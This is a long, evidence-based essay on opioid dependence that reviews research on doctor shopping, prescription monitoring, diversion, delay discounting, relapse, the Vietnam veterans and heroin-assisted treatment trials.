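The Massachusetts figures cover only the most tightly controlled opioids, and the Victorian ones include tranquillisers, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The California definition is loose enough to count a patient as a doctor shopper if their usual doctor was away for one refill. Under the stricter definitions, doctor shopping is rare, but the people who do it obtain several times their proportional share of the prescriptions.

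Many people in McDonald and Carlson's extreme group were probably taking the drugs themselves. The group bought the equivalent of 109 mg of morphine per person per day, which is a high dose, but a tolerant person could take it. That average could also include some people who took little and others who sold a lot. *Doctor shopping among chronic noncancer pain patients treated with opioids*, a study from Quebec, found that patients who doctor shopped were about five times as likely to overdose, which also suggests personal use. That estimate is imprecise because there were few overdoses.

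Doctor shoppers also seem to have relied on one doctor more than the term suggests. *The majority of opioid prescriptions in Israel between 2010 and 2020* cites a California study in which they received 40 percent of their total opioid dose from their main prescriber and 9 percent from prescribers they saw once. The heroin buyers in Boston similarly knew several dealers but generally used one.

### When doctors could check

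Nearly all American states now have a prescription drug monitoring programme, a database in which doctors and pharmacists can look up what a patient has already received. Few doctors used these databases at first. A year after Florida set up its programme, fewer than one in ten doctors there had created a login, according to Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*.

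Buchmueller and Carey used claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, to compare states that required doctors to check a prescription monitoring database with states that did not. The databases had no measurable effect where checking was optional. Where it was required, the share of patients with five or more prescribers fell by 8 percent, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by more than 15 percent.

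*Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* describes a randomised trial of 754 patients who had used at least three prescribers and three pharmacies within three months. Researchers sent some patients' prescription records to their prescribers, with advice such as keeping to one prescriber. Over a year, the number of prescribers these patients used fell by 24 percent more than in the comparison group.

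The numbers would fall if patients had been hiding information from their doctors, but also if patients had hidden nothing and their doctors, once informed, coordinated their care better.

In Victoria, the rate of patients seeing four or more prescribers fell by about 15 percent as soon as prescription monitoring began, although checking was still optional. The rate did not drop again when checking became compulsory a year later. Doctors there commonly received alerts in the software they already used, which may explain why the optional programme worked better than optional programmes in the United States.

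Some patients turned to other supplies. Buchmueller and Carey found that residents of states with compulsory checks began to get more of their opioids from prescribers in other states. *Intended and Unintended Health Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* (2022), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, describes a study by Simone Balestra and colleagues, who found that 13 percent fewer patients received an opioid prescription after monitoring began. They estimate that one in six people who lost their prescription opioids started using heroin. Deaths from common prescription opioids fell by 7 percent, but a rise in heroin and fentanyl deaths fully offset the reduction.

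If that estimate is right, many people found a new way around a new obstacle, which is one sign of resourcefulness. But it also means that five out of six did not start heroin. Some of them may have bought other people's tablets, and others presumably stopped or put up with the pain. The study found no change in how many people sought treatment.

The evidence on heroin is also divided. A study led by Mir Ali, an economist at the federal agency for substance abuse, found no increase in people starting heroin, according to The Rheumatologist, a magazine for doctors. UPI's *Programs to monitor opioid drug use may drive some to heroin* (2018) describes a review of 17 studies, of which ten linked monitoring to fewer opioid overdose deaths and three found more heroin deaths afterwards. Fentanyl was spreading through the heroin supply during part of this period, which makes it harder to tell how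 many of the deaths were due to monitoring. Some people probably switched from prescription opioids to heroin, but how many is uncertain.

### Forgery and diversion

Forgery is the most obviously planned kind of prescription fraud, and it seems to be one of the less common kinds. *Predictors of opioid misuse in patients with chronic pain* followed pain clinic patients for a year and found that 62 of them, or 32 percent, misused opioids by the clinic's rules. Ten habitually obtained opioids from several providers, two forged prescriptions and one diverted medication. The largest group, 25 patients, tested positive for cocaine or amphetamines, which does not imply that they obtained opioids by fraud.

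Pharmacists see more forgery because people bring forged prescriptions to them. In *Evaluation of Medicine Abuse Trends in Community Pharmacies*, which covers a region of southern Europe, about 24 percent of the requests that pharmacists reported as medicine abuse came with a prescription that was probably forged, and 59 percent came with no prescription. French pharmacists reported about 11,000 suspect prescription forms between 2010 and 2019, according to *Gabapentinoid Abuse in France*. That is roughly 1,100 a year for the whole country and all prescription drugs, not counting an unknown number of forgeries that pharmacists did not notice.

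Diversion means giving a prescribed drug to someone else or using it in a way no doctor prescribed. The person who takes the drug often doesn't have to deceive anyone. Filter's *SAMHSA’s National Drug Use Survey Continues to Be Weird About Fentanyl* reports that in the US government's 2024 drug survey, 50 percent of people who misused prescription painkillers had got them from a friend, relative, dealer or stranger, and 44 percent from a health care source. Someone who takes a cousin's leftover tablets has not had to fool a doctor, and the cousin may not have either.

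Estimates of total diversion differ widely. *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (2025) estimates that over half of the opioids dispensed by pharmacies in 2008 to 2010 went to non-medical use. It examined how local opioid shipments changed when a pharmacy stopped serving this trade. The method assumes that medical users can readily move to a competing pharmacy, so any sales that do not reappear nearby were probably non-medical. This could count some pain patients as non-medical users if other pharmacies turned them away. The US Drug Enforcement Administration's diversion estimates for 2026, reported in Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly*, are 0.53 percent for hydrocodone and 0.69 percent for oxycodone. Opioid prescribing has fallen sharply since 2010, but a gap this large suggests that the two sets of estimates measure different things.

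McDonald and Carlson's estimate, the higher one, attributes 4 percent to doctor shopping. If that is even roughly right, most diverted opioids did not come from patients deceiving a series of doctors.

### Candour in interviews

People who might lie to a doctor about their drug use often tell researchers the truth. Bharat, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement between self-reported illicit drug use and biological samples*, reviewed 207 studies that compared people's statements about their drug use with tests, mostly of urine, saliva or hair. Overall agreement was above 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Statements were generally reliable in clinical trials and wherever the answer had no consequences for work, treatment or the law.

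*Validity of Timeline Follow-Back for self-reported use of cannabis* (2012) reviewed a method in which interviewers use a calendar to help people remember their drug use. It too found that people with substance use disorders reported their use accurately. However, it found lower agreement in randomised trials, where Bharat and colleagues had found higher. Trial participants may sometimes want to please the staff treating them.

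People whose self-reports don't match their drug tests aren't necessarily lying. Connections' *Self-reported illicit drug use in research and considerations for the future* (2023) explains that most drugs are detectable for only two or three days in blood, urine or saliva, and that cheap screening tests produce both false positives and false negatives. Buyers may also not know what a dealer has sold them. Tests also can't detect self-deception. For example, a man can report every drink correctly but wrongly believe he could stop tomorrow.

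These findings support an inference about purpose:

1. If addiction made people generally dishonest, they would lie about their drug use to nearly everyone.
2. If they lie for a purpose, they should lie mainly when the truth would cost them something.
3. Some people lie to doctors and pharmacists, who can refuse them the drug.
4. People with drug problems are mostly candid with researchers who promise confidentiality and cannot refuse them anything.
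5. So their deception is probably selective, and they choose it with some idea of what each listener will do.

The Baltimore interviews fit the fourth step, since the men showed no sign of deliberately hiding crimes. But the evidence for the third and fourth steps comes from different people, which weakens the argument. A patient who forges prescriptions may refuse to be interviewed, and the people who agree may be unusually honest. A better test would ask the same patients the same questions twice, with the doctor who prescribes for them asking once and a researcher who has promised not to tell the doctor asking once.

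Bharat and colleagues also found that agreement was considerably higher when researchers told participants that they would be tested, so some of the candour may come from expecting to be caught rather than from trust. Even so, people who become more truthful when lying would be pointless are responding to consequences, as the argument predicts.

### Wouldn't anyone conceal it?

A critic could object that people hide drug use because it is illegal and shameful, whether or not they are dependent. The evidence strongly supports this. Most people on that night out were presumably not dependent, yet far more tested positive than admitted recent use. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes a Chicago community survey in which hair tests found much more recent cocaine and heroin use than residents had reported.

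Concealment also varies with local attitudes. At music festivals studied in *Prevalence and Misreporting of Illicit Drug Use*, tests found more drug use than people admitted in Sweden, but not in Belgium. *The validity of self-reported drug use with urine test* found that many users in north-western Iran, where drug use is not socially accepted, denied using drugs. The paper contrasts them with Turkmen in northern Iran, who use opium as a traditional medicine without stigma. In a study there, 93 percent of those who tested positive had reported their use.

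This kind of shame can keep people from admitting drug use even when they are promised confidentiality. In *Validity of self-reported substance use*, also from Iran, only 39 percent of interviewees who tested positive for opium had admitted taking it in the past 72 hours. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds only where people believe it is safe to tell the truth, and that belief depends on more than what the researcher tells them.

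The critic is right that concealment isn't unique to addiction. But it still has a purpose, since the clubbers and the Iranian opium users also had something to protect. Stigma explains concealment much better than it explains deception to obtain a drug. A person who only wanted to avoid shame would stay away from doctors, because asking a third doctor for opioids gives one more person a chance to find out.

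Some pain patients whom researchers count as deceivers may have deceived nobody. In Victoria, 96 percent of the episodes in which a patient saw four or more prescribers took place within a single clinic, where doctors can usually read one another's notes. This figure may be too high, because only about 55 percent of practices in the area supplied records and the study missed visits to the others. But about one in nine of these patients was 85 or older, and many of them may have seen whichever doctor was free. McDonald and Carlson also cite a California study that found no evidence of more abuse among patients with two to five prescribers than among patients with one.

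Poor coordination cannot fully explain why some patients see several prescribers. Before monitoring began in Victoria, about 16 in every 1,000 patients on medicines it would cover saw four or more prescribers, compared with 5 in 1,000 on medicines it would not cover, such as antidepressants. Buchmueller and Carey also note that patients very rarely get antidepressants or cholesterol drugs from many prescribers. Some of the difference could still be innocent, since a patient whose pain flares up suddenly may see whoever is available. A patient who misleads a second doctor because the first has left her in severe pain is acting purposefully, but perhaps to relieve pain rather than craving or withdrawal.

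Suspicion can also give patients a reason to hide things from their doctors. *Opioid deprescribing* reports that monitoring sometimes strains trust between patients and doctors and leaves pain undertreated. A patient who has seen this happen may decide not to mention the extra tablets an emergency doctor gave her after a fall. If her own doctor later finds them recorded in the database, her silence will look like doctor shopping.

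## Neglect, risk-taking and relapse

Someone can be skilled at getting a drug while neglecting everything else. For example, a patient who has worked out exactly what her surgeon will believe may not have eaten that day. The popular image of the addict emphasizes the neglect, such as dirty clothes, a lost job or a hungry child. That image is partly accurate, but not caring is only one of several reasons people neglect things.

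### Why things go undone

Suppose a father who is dependent on heroin doesn't make his daughter's breakfast. He may be nodding off after a dose, or out raising money because he woke up in withdrawal, or her breakfast may matter less to him than it used to. If intoxication is the cause, the neglect should come and go with the dose. If the cause is a lack of money or time, the neglect should shrink when heroin gets cheaper. If his values have changed, the neglect should continue even when he is awake and well and has money.

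Syringe sharing depends a great deal on access to clean needles, though it can look like plain disregard for one's own health. *Ability to access community-based needle-syringe programs and injecting behaviors among drug users*, a survey in Hunan, China, found that 16.3 percent of people with poor access to clean needles shared needles, compared with 12.7 percent of those with moderate access and 2.5 percent of those with good access. The people with good access also injected less often, which gave them fewer occasions to share, so access may not explain the whole difference. Still, people who didn't care about infection would have little reason to use clean needles.

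Withdrawal can also make people seem not to care whether they live. *Case report*, on the hospital care of severe opioid withdrawal, describes a woman who injected fentanyl daily and planned to leave hospital early, although this would have raised her risk of sepsis. She was in withdrawal, in pain and craving, and some of the usual treatments were not controlling these symptoms. She had used illicit fentanyl on the ward. Yet she valued her outpatient programme, which prescribed her injectable heroin, and wanted to stay on it.

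The evidence on work is similarly mixed. Some people dependent on heroin hold jobs, and in the Australian cohort described in *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health*, those whose main income at the start was a wage were less likely to overdose. A job may protect people by giving them a reason to limit their use, or people whose use is already limited may find it easier to keep a job. The Harlem participants' spending on food and shelter hardly varied with how often they used heroin, which also counts against the idea that heroin gradually displaces everything else. But they spent so little on either that their spending had little room to fall.

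Caring for children is a harder test than holding a job, because a small child can't wait until a parent feels better. Rosenbaum listed motherhood among the things that made the hustle difficult for women. It would have been much less of a difficulty for mothers who had stopped looking after their children, so some dependent parents evidently do keep up the care, though this doesn't show how well or for how long. Leaving a child with a grandmother every afternoon might be neglect, or it might be the most responsible choice open to a mother who has to find heroin. Child-protection workers also get a skewed view, because they meet the families in which care has broken down and have no reason to visit a mother on a steady dose of methadone who gets her children to school.

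Dependence by definition involves some change in priorities, but a person's priorities while using may not be the ones they would choose overall. *Drug use among people in prison* (Favril, Strang and Fazel, 2025) cites interviews in which women described prison as a temporary respite from lives dominated by addiction. This suggests that heroin was not the only thing they valued.

### Delay discounting

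Psychologists have a more exact way of describing one change in values. Delay discounting is the loss of value that a reward suffers because a person has to wait for it. The usual formula, which *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* takes from the psychologist James Mazur, is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where A is the size of the delayed reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k is the rate at which that person discounts. Researchers estimate k by asking people to choose many times between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. A higher k means a stronger preference for having the money soon. The reward loses half its value when D equals 1/k.

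*White matter signatures of addiction diverge across opioids, cannabis and nicotine* reports a mean k of 0.084 for people dependent on opioids and 0.045 for healthy controls. With the delay in days, $100 would be worth the following amounts now:

| Delay | k = 0.045 (controls) | k = 0.084 (opioid dependence) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $99 | $97 |
| 1 day | $96 | $92 |
| 30 days | $43 | $28 |
| 1 year | $6 | $3 |

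A delay of about 22 days halves the value of $100 for the controls, compared with about 12 days for the people dependent on opioids. The means probably understate the typical difference, because a few people in each group had very high discount rates. When the researchers took logarithms to deal with this, the typical rate in the opioid group was nearly three times that of the controls. The bottom row should not be taken too literally for either group, because few people would swap $100 next year for $6 today, and a year is probably well beyond the delays the researchers used to estimate k.

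Other studies mostly agree. Madden, Petry and colleagues (1997), in *Impulsive and self-control choices in opiate-dependent patients*, found that people dependent on opioids discounted delayed money more than people who did not use drugs, and discounted delayed heroin more than delayed money. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* cites another early study, in which heroin users' discount rates were twice those of controls, and a pooled estimate of 0.76 standard deviations for the gap between people dependent on opiates and controls. If scores follow a normal curve in both groups, a randomly chosen member of the opiate group would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 70 percent of the time. Many people dependent on opiates would still be more patient than many people who are not.

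Not every study finds the difference. *Decomposing decision mechanisms* compared women with and without a substance use disorder and found no significant difference in how they discounted gains.

The heroin result also has an explanation that doesn't involve poor judgment. A large quantity of heroin next year is of little use to someone who is ill tonight, and may be unwelcome to someone in treatment who hopes to have stopped by then. Discounting money steeply can also be sensible, since a person who may lose his room next week, or who doubts the money will ever arrive, has good reason to take a smaller sum now.

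It is also unclear whether steep discounting comes before dependence or results from it. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* reports that recovered users discount at normal rates, and that a later study found successful treatment lowers the rate. But *Neurocognitive Impulsivity in Opiate Users at Different Lengths of Abstinence* found no relation between discounting and how long former heroin users had been abstinent. That study compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's discounting had changed.

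### Short horizons and skilful days

A time horizon is how far ahead people think, whereas discounting measures how much they value a future reward. Petry, Bickel and Arnett (1998), in *Shortened time horizons and insensitivity to future consequences in heroin-addicts*, compared 34 heroin users in buprenorphine treatment with 59 people who did not use drugs. The heroin users scored lower on a questionnaire about orientation to the future. When asked to predict future events, they were less likely to name distant ones or to list events in a systematic order.

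The review *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* describes an early experiment in which people listed ten future events in their lives and said when each was likely to happen. Healthy participants looked ahead about five years on average, and heroin users about nine days. The nine-day average may partly reflect the heroin users' most pressing concerns. Someone with a court date on Thursday and nowhere to live after the weekend, for example, could fill much of the list with events due by the end of next week.

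In interviews reviewed in *Temporal Experience in Addiction and Recovery*, people in active addiction described the future in little detail, and some could not describe it at all. In some accounts, though, people decided to stop because they thought about death or trouble in the near future, so the future could still motivate them when it was close enough.

The table above largely explains how someone who barely thinks past next week can also keep up with several dealers, hold a stock for one of them and judge which neighbour will lend him $5, as the Harlem and Boston researchers recorded. Heroin users plan mainly over hours, and over eight hours the two groups' valuations differ by a dollar or two in a hundred. Over a month they differ much more. A man can therefore spend an afternoon raising money with great patience and skill while giving almost no weight to what his life will be like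 next spring. Discounting the future also helps him keep raising money, since many of the costs that might put him off, such as a prison sentence or liver disease, lie in the part of the future he discounts.

One of Petry and colleagues' results is harder to explain by a short time horizon. Their participants also played a card game in which some decks paid more at first but lost money overall. The heroin users were less likely than controls to win, and chose more often from a deck with large immediate gains and larger losses later. Those losses came within minutes, in the same session, so a time horizon as long as nine days can't explain the heroin users' choices. They may instead have been slow to learn from losses that were rare and unpredictable. The hustle depends less on this kind of learning than one might expect, because a buyer who picks a bad dealer usually finds out the same day.

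### Risks taken for the drug

The man in Harlem who burgled a dealer's apartment took over $8,000 from someone who was unlikely to call the police but might well come looking for him. Most people who buy heroin take a smaller version of this risk when they carry cash to sellers they could not easily report for robbing them. The risk of arrest on any one day is much lower. The Baltimore police made about one arrest for every 165 crime-days, so it was not wildly unreasonable for a thief to ignore the possibility on a given day, but over a year of near-daily crime he could expect to be arrested once or twice.

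Overdose is a much more immediate danger. In *The Ontario Integrated Supervised Injection Services Cohort Study*, 38.6 percent of participants, all people who injected drugs in Toronto, had overdosed in the previous six months, and 70 percent had overdosed at some time. In *Syndemic factors associated with non-fatal overdose among young opioid users*, 46.6 percent of the young New Yorkers surveyed had overdosed at least once. People with this much experience of overdose almost certainly know the danger.

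People who inject drugs take some precautions but not others. In Toronto, 14.9 percent had borrowed a used syringe, but 37.2 percent had shared other equipment such as cookers or filters. Most had injected alone, which leaves nobody to call for help. Hiding drug use from family can therefore make an overdose more dangerous, because the person has to inject where relatives can't see.

Withdrawal changes these choices in at least two ways. It makes a dose worth more, because the dose now ends an illness as well as giving whatever pleasure is left. It may also make people less patient in general. Giordano and colleagues (2002) tested 13 people in treatment for opioid dependence two hours after a dose of buprenorphine and again five days after a dose, when it had worn off. The review *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* reports that these people discounted both delayed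 money and delayed heroin more steeply in withdrawal, at every amount tested. The result is suggestive, but another 13 people started the study and did not continue, mostly because they used opioids or did not come back. The review also found that going without a reward does not always have this effect.

The formula also leaves out how unpleasant the wait itself can be. A woman might have heroin at midnight but no clean syringe until a pharmacy opens at eight. She loses very little by waiting if she feels well, but in withdrawal she has to weigh eight certain hours of vomiting and cramps against an infection that may never happen and would take years to harm her. She could choose a used syringe without having become a more reckless person in any lasting way.

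Risk-taking can also fall a great deal. Over 18 to 20 years, the proportion of the Australian cohort who had overdosed in the past year fell from 25.2 to 5.0 percent, and the proportion who had shared needles in the past month fell from 33.8 to 4.3 percent. Some of this may be because the people who took the greatest risks had died. But people who had spent time in maintenance treatment were about half as likely to have overdosed. This fits the midnight example, because maintenance treatment prevents withdrawal, though people who enter treatment and stay in it may be more cautious to begin with.

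### Relapse after detoxification and prison

People who are dependent on opioids usually start using again after a few weeks away from the drug. If they simply took what was in front of them, that time away might be enough to end their use. Smyth, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Lapse and relapse following inpatient treatment of opiate dependence*, interviewed 109 patients who had entered a residential service in Ireland for detoxification. After treatment, 91 percent relapsed, meaning they returned to daily use, and 59 percent relapsed within a week.

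These patients were treated in the late 1990s, and more recent figures vary widely. *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment* (Naeem, Rasheed and Ali, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, most of them about alcohol. In the opioid samples, 18 to 50 percent were abstinent six to twelve months after treatment. Stopping maintenance treatment is also risky. *Discontinuation of psychotropic medication* reports a relapse rate of 71 percent within a month of stopping methadone or buprenorphine. For patients who developed an opioid use disorder while taking opioids for chronic pain, the rate was 23 percent after a year.

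Part of the variation in relapse rates comes from how researchers count participants who drop out. In *Reliability and clinical utility of heroin craving questionnaire factors in treatment-enrolled individuals*, 34 percent of 128 participants returned to use, while 26 percent stayed abstinent and came to all four visits. Most of the others withdrew or lost contact. The relapse rate rises to 57 percent if only people with known outcomes are counted, and to 74 percent if everyone else is assumed to have relapsed.

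In the first British study to follow opiate users forward from treatment, Bradley and colleagues found that 71 percent of 80 people used opiates within six weeks of discharge, but this first use did not generally lead to a full return to dependence.

Favril and colleagues report that 50 to 60 percent of people who used drugs before prison stop while inside, and that many return to about their old level of use after release. *Tracking Study on the Relapse and Aftercare Effect of Drug Patients* followed 510 people released from compulsory detoxification in China. About 48 percent used drugs again during the year of the study, 74 percent of them in the first week.

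People can return to drug use within days of leaving prison, and some die as a result. In a study of more than 30,000 people released from prisons in Washington State, which Favril and colleagues cite, the risk of dying from an overdose in the first two weeks was over 100 times that of the general population. The main reason is probably lost tolerance. Participants in *Expected to happen*, an interview study of people recently released from jail, explained that people go back to the amount they used before, which their bodies can no longer take. *Characteristics of deaths due to drug‐related causes among individuals recently released* examined 597 British deaths within a month of release from prison. Of the deaths whose timing was known, 45 percent came within two days of release, so these people must have obtained drugs almost at once.

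However, relapse is weaker evidence of resourceful persistence than these numbers suggest. A man who crosses a city to find his old dealer and a man whose cousin hands him a bag at the prison gate have both relapsed, but only the first has shown much persistence. Better evidence comes from *The Leeds Evaluation of Efficacy of Detoxification Study (LEEDS) prisons project*, in which 43 percent of participating prisoners kept getting and using illicit opiates during their first days in prison, while staff were giving them medication for withdrawal. They had to find a supply in a place designed to prevent it. People who relapse have also often tried to stop several times, and going back to treatment after a fourth failure shows persistence in trying to quit.

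### Cues, stress and availability

In interviews 18 to 36 months after residential treatment, people who had used opioids again most often blamed low mood and craving (62 percent each), followed by easy access to heroin (48 percent) and missing the treatment centre's support (43 percent). They typically named four causes, so looking for a single trigger would be a mistake. People explaining a relapse long afterwards may also remember being miserable more clearly than walking past a dealer.

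Other evidence links stress and low mood to relapse. Naeem and colleagues found that people who had relapsed were about 1.45 standard deviations more depressed than people who had not. But relapsing is itself depressing, and the gap is so large that some of the depression probably came afterwards.

Drug availability and drug cues are hard to separate because they tend to be in the same place. A person released from prison often goes home to a street that reminds him of heroin and where it is also sold. One participant in *Just fighting for my life to stay alive*, a study of the first hours after release, said of people who call themselves clean after three months in jail that "you're clean because the drugs weren't available". Yet others in the study, facing the same choice of whether to use drugs, looked for treatment or a recovery group on their first day out.

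Delay discounting suggests how availability could undo a sincere decision. Suppose someone with the opioid group's k of 0.084 can choose between $50 in 30 days and $100 in 50 days. These are worth $14 and $19 to him now, so he prefers to wait for the $100. Thirty days later, the $50 is available at once and the $100, still 20 days away, is worth only $37 to him, so he takes the $50. A person with the controls' k of 0.045 would value the $100 at $53 and keep waiting. If abstinence works in a similar way, someone might honestly prefer health to heroin while in a clinic, then change his mind when heroin is ten minutes away. The numbers are only illustrative, since heroin isn't money. There is a separate dispute about whether such a relapse is a choice at all or a habit set off by familiar surroundings.

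Relapse also depends on what people expect from the drug and on the help they get. *Opioid-related treatment, interventions, and outcomes among incarcerated persons* describes a trial with 308 people who had been in jail or prison. Over 24 weeks, 43 percent of those given monthly injections of naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids, relapsed, compared with 64 percent of those given usual treatment. In the Chinese study, 27 percent of people with aftercare used drugs again, compared with 57 percent of those without it.

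### The Vietnam veterans

American soldiers who served in Vietnam are the most famous exception to these relapse rates. In 1971, after two congressmen claimed that 10 to 15 percent of servicemen in Vietnam were addicted to heroin, the government began testing soldiers' urine before they left. Those who tested positive had to go through detoxification, which delayed their return by two weeks. The epidemiologist Lee Robins then studied a random sample of 450 enlisted men who had returned in September 1971, and another 450 who had tested positive that month. *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) summarises her findings.

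In the random sample, 34 percent had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20 percent had used enough opiates to have withdrawal symptoms for two days or more. In the 8 to 12 months after their return, 10 percent used heroin at all and just under 1 percent became dependent again. Even if that 1 percent all came from the 20 percent who had been dependent in Vietnam, only about one in twenty of the dependent men relapsed into dependence in that time. Two years later, 2 percent of the veterans were dependent, and 5 percent had been dependent at some point since coming home.

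People disbelieved the findings at first, and some claimed the study was a cover-up. But Robins's team had interviewed 95 percent of the men and collected urine from 92 percent, and the tests generally agreed with what the men said.

Most of the veterans said heroin was easy to get where they lived. They said they had stayed away from it because they feared addiction, illness or arrest, and because family and friends strongly disapproved. Addiction, illness and arrest are delayed consequences, so these men, many of whom had been dependent a few months earlier, were giving considerable weight to the future.

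Hall and Weier emphasise that heroin was much worse value at home than in Vietnam. In Vietnam it was about 90 percent pure and a day's supply cost $6, so most men smoked it. At home a $20 bag was less than 10 percent pure, and injecting was the efficient way to use it, but few of the men had injected. In Vietnam the men had also used heroin mainly behind the lines or on leave rather than in the field, and most used it less than daily, so many had kept it separate from the most dangerous part of their work.

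The men had also left behind the places where they used heroin, whereas a released prisoner usually returns to the places where he used. This supports the idea that cues matter more than availability alone, but price, purity, danger and company also changed when the men came home, and the study can't separate their effects. The men kept using cannabis, amphetamines and barbiturates at similar rates, and three years after their return more than a third had serious problems with alcohol, especially those who had used heroin in Vietnam.

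The few soldiers who became dependent again had generally used opiates and other illicit drugs before the war and had injected heroin during it. The very small number of them who sought treatment relapsed about as often as patients treated at Lexington. Many soldiers who became dependent in Vietnam would probably never have tried heroin at home, and they stopped without going to a clinic. Relapse rates of 70 to 90 percent come from people who had already failed to stop on their own, so these rates are a poor guide to relapse among everyone who has ever been dependent.

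## What people do when their supply is guaranteed

Most people who relapse have to buy heroin, but a few thousand patients in Europe and Canada get pharmaceutical heroin from a clinic, and far more people get methadone. These patients are the closest thing to a human test of the claim that addicts would do nothing more if their supply were assured. If the claim is right, they should stop looking for drugs and do little else instead. It also matters whether they keep needing larger doses, and what they do when somebody threatens to end the supply.

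### How the treatment works

One dose of methadone prevents withdrawal for at least a day. Norwegian patients on methadone or the similar drug buprenorphine take it under daily supervision or, if they are stable, collect up to two weeks' supply to use at home. About 73 percent are still in treatment after a year, according to *Factors associated with changes in opioid analgesic prescribing after opioid agonist treatment*. Retention has often been worse elsewhere. *New Approaches in Drug Dependence* cites reviews from the 1990s in which 30 to 70 percent of patients left methadone treatment within two years. Strict controls may be part of the reason patients leave. Clinics supervise doses partly to keep methadone off the illegal market, and *Leaving the Norwegian opioid maintenance treatment program* reports that many patients find such controls degrading.

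Heroin-assisted treatment is mostly for people whom methadone has not helped. Swiss patients must be at least 18, have been dependent on opioids for at least two years, and have tried other treatment at least twice without success, according to *Exploring why patients in heroin-assisted treatment are getting incarcerated*.

*Heroin three times a day* (Minutella, 2026) describes a visit to a clinic in Dortmund. Staff test each patient for alcohol, then watch from behind a glass partition while the patient injects at a small table. The patient shows them the empty syringe and waits for permission to leave. Klaus, a 54-year-old who has been addicted to heroin since he was 14, does this three times a day. When Minutella met him outside the clinic, he was hurrying to get to work.

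Clinics in Norway offer heroin twice a day. Patients can spend up to two hours there daily, including the wait, a conversation with staff and at least 20 minutes of observation after an injection, according to *Patients’ satisfaction with heroin-assisted treatment*. Because heroin wears off quickly, patients also receive methadone or slow-release morphine for the night.

Planners in Norway estimated that free heroin would attract up to 300 patients, but the two clinics had only about 100 in November 2024, according to *It's a delicate balance*, a study of the clinicians' experiences. The entry rules probably explain some of the shortfall, and having to travel to the clinic twice a day would put off people who live far away.

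These patients still seek the drug to some extent, since they travel to a clinic and wait there to get it. This takes two hours a day, more than twice as long as the average heroin purchase took in Boston, though the Boston figure left out the time spent raising money. The visits require punctuality but very little ingenuity, because patients don't have to find a seller or work out what to do if the seller doesn't appear.

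### Does the search for street drugs stop?

Most methadone patients use much less street heroin than before, though many still use some. *Association between methadone dose and concomitant cocaine use in methadone maintenance treatment* surveyed 613 patients, and 64 percent said they had used no heroin in the past 30 days. The others had used it on an average of about eight days. Among patients on high doses, 25 percent had used any, compared with 42 percent on medium doses and 37 percent on low ones. This suggests that some patients buy heroin because their methadone dose is too low. The rate may be higher on medium doses than on low ones because doctors raise the dose when a patient keeps using.

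Switzerland began prescribing heroin in specialised clinics in 1994. The main Swiss study followed more than a thousand patients but had no comparison group. Researchers in other countries then ran randomised trials, which compared heroin with oral methadone:

| Trial | Patients | Measure | Heroin | Oral methadone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, inhaled heroin | 375 | Improved after 12 months | 50% | 27% |
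| Netherlands, injected heroin | 174 | Improved after 12 months | 56% | 31% |
| Germany | 1,032 | Still in the assigned treatment after 12 months | 67% | 40% |
| Canada (NAOMI) | 251 | In treatment or drug-free after 12 months | 88% | 54% |
| England (RIOTT) | 127 | Largely off street heroin in months 4 to 6 | 72% | 27% |

The Dutch patients who received heroin also took methadone. They counted as improved if their physical health, mental health or social functioning got at least 40 percent better without a serious decline in the others. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* quotes the results, which amount to about one extra improved patient for every four given heroin. About half the heroin patients did not improve by this standard, even with a free supply.

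The English trial had a third group, who injected methadone under supervision. *Methodology for the Randomised Injecting Opioid Treatment Trial (RIOTT)* (Lintzeris, Strang and colleagues, 2006) describes this design, which helps separate the effect of heroin from the effect of being allowed to inject. About 39 percent of the injectable methadone group largely gave up street heroin. That is closer to the oral methadone result than to the heroin result, so which drug people receive seems to matter more than whether they inject it.

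The trials probably exaggerate heroin's advantage somewhat. Patients knew which drug they were getting, and many had presumably joined in the hope of getting heroin. According to *Substitution treatment for opioid addicts in Germany*, the German trial took only people whom methadone had not helped or who had been out of treatment for at least six months. Some of those assigned to methadone never started it, which lowered that group's retention. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the two drugs would compare among people who are content with methadone.

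In 2011 Marica Ferri and colleagues published a Cochrane systematic review of eight randomised trials. They concluded that heroin, given alongside methadone, helps long-term users stay in treatment and reduce their use of illegal drugs. They also found that serious adverse events were more common with heroin, and recommended it only for people for whom other treatment has failed.

The Baltimore crime studies left open whether men commit fewer crimes off heroin because they no longer use it or because they no longer have to pay for it. The trials also help answer this question, because clinic patients keep using heroin but don't pay for it. According to *Study* (2009), a news summary of a review by the drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter, patients in the German programme went from an average of 15.6 days of crime to 2.5 over twelve months.

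The summary doesn't give the period over which these days of crime were counted, but it was probably a month. Participants in the Canadian trial who later received injectable drugs had reported about 15 days of illegal activity in the month before the trial, going by the group averages in *Differential long-term outcomes for voluntary and involuntary transition*. If the German figures are also monthly, crime fell from about 190 days a year to 30. This drop was roughly sixfold, like the one in Baltimore, even though the German patients still took heroin every day. The cost of heroin therefore probably explains much more of the crime than its effects on the user do.

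Some of the fall in crime would have happened anyway, because people often enter treatment when their lives are going especially badly. Crime also fell in the methadone groups, and the heroin groups did significantly better in only some of the trials.

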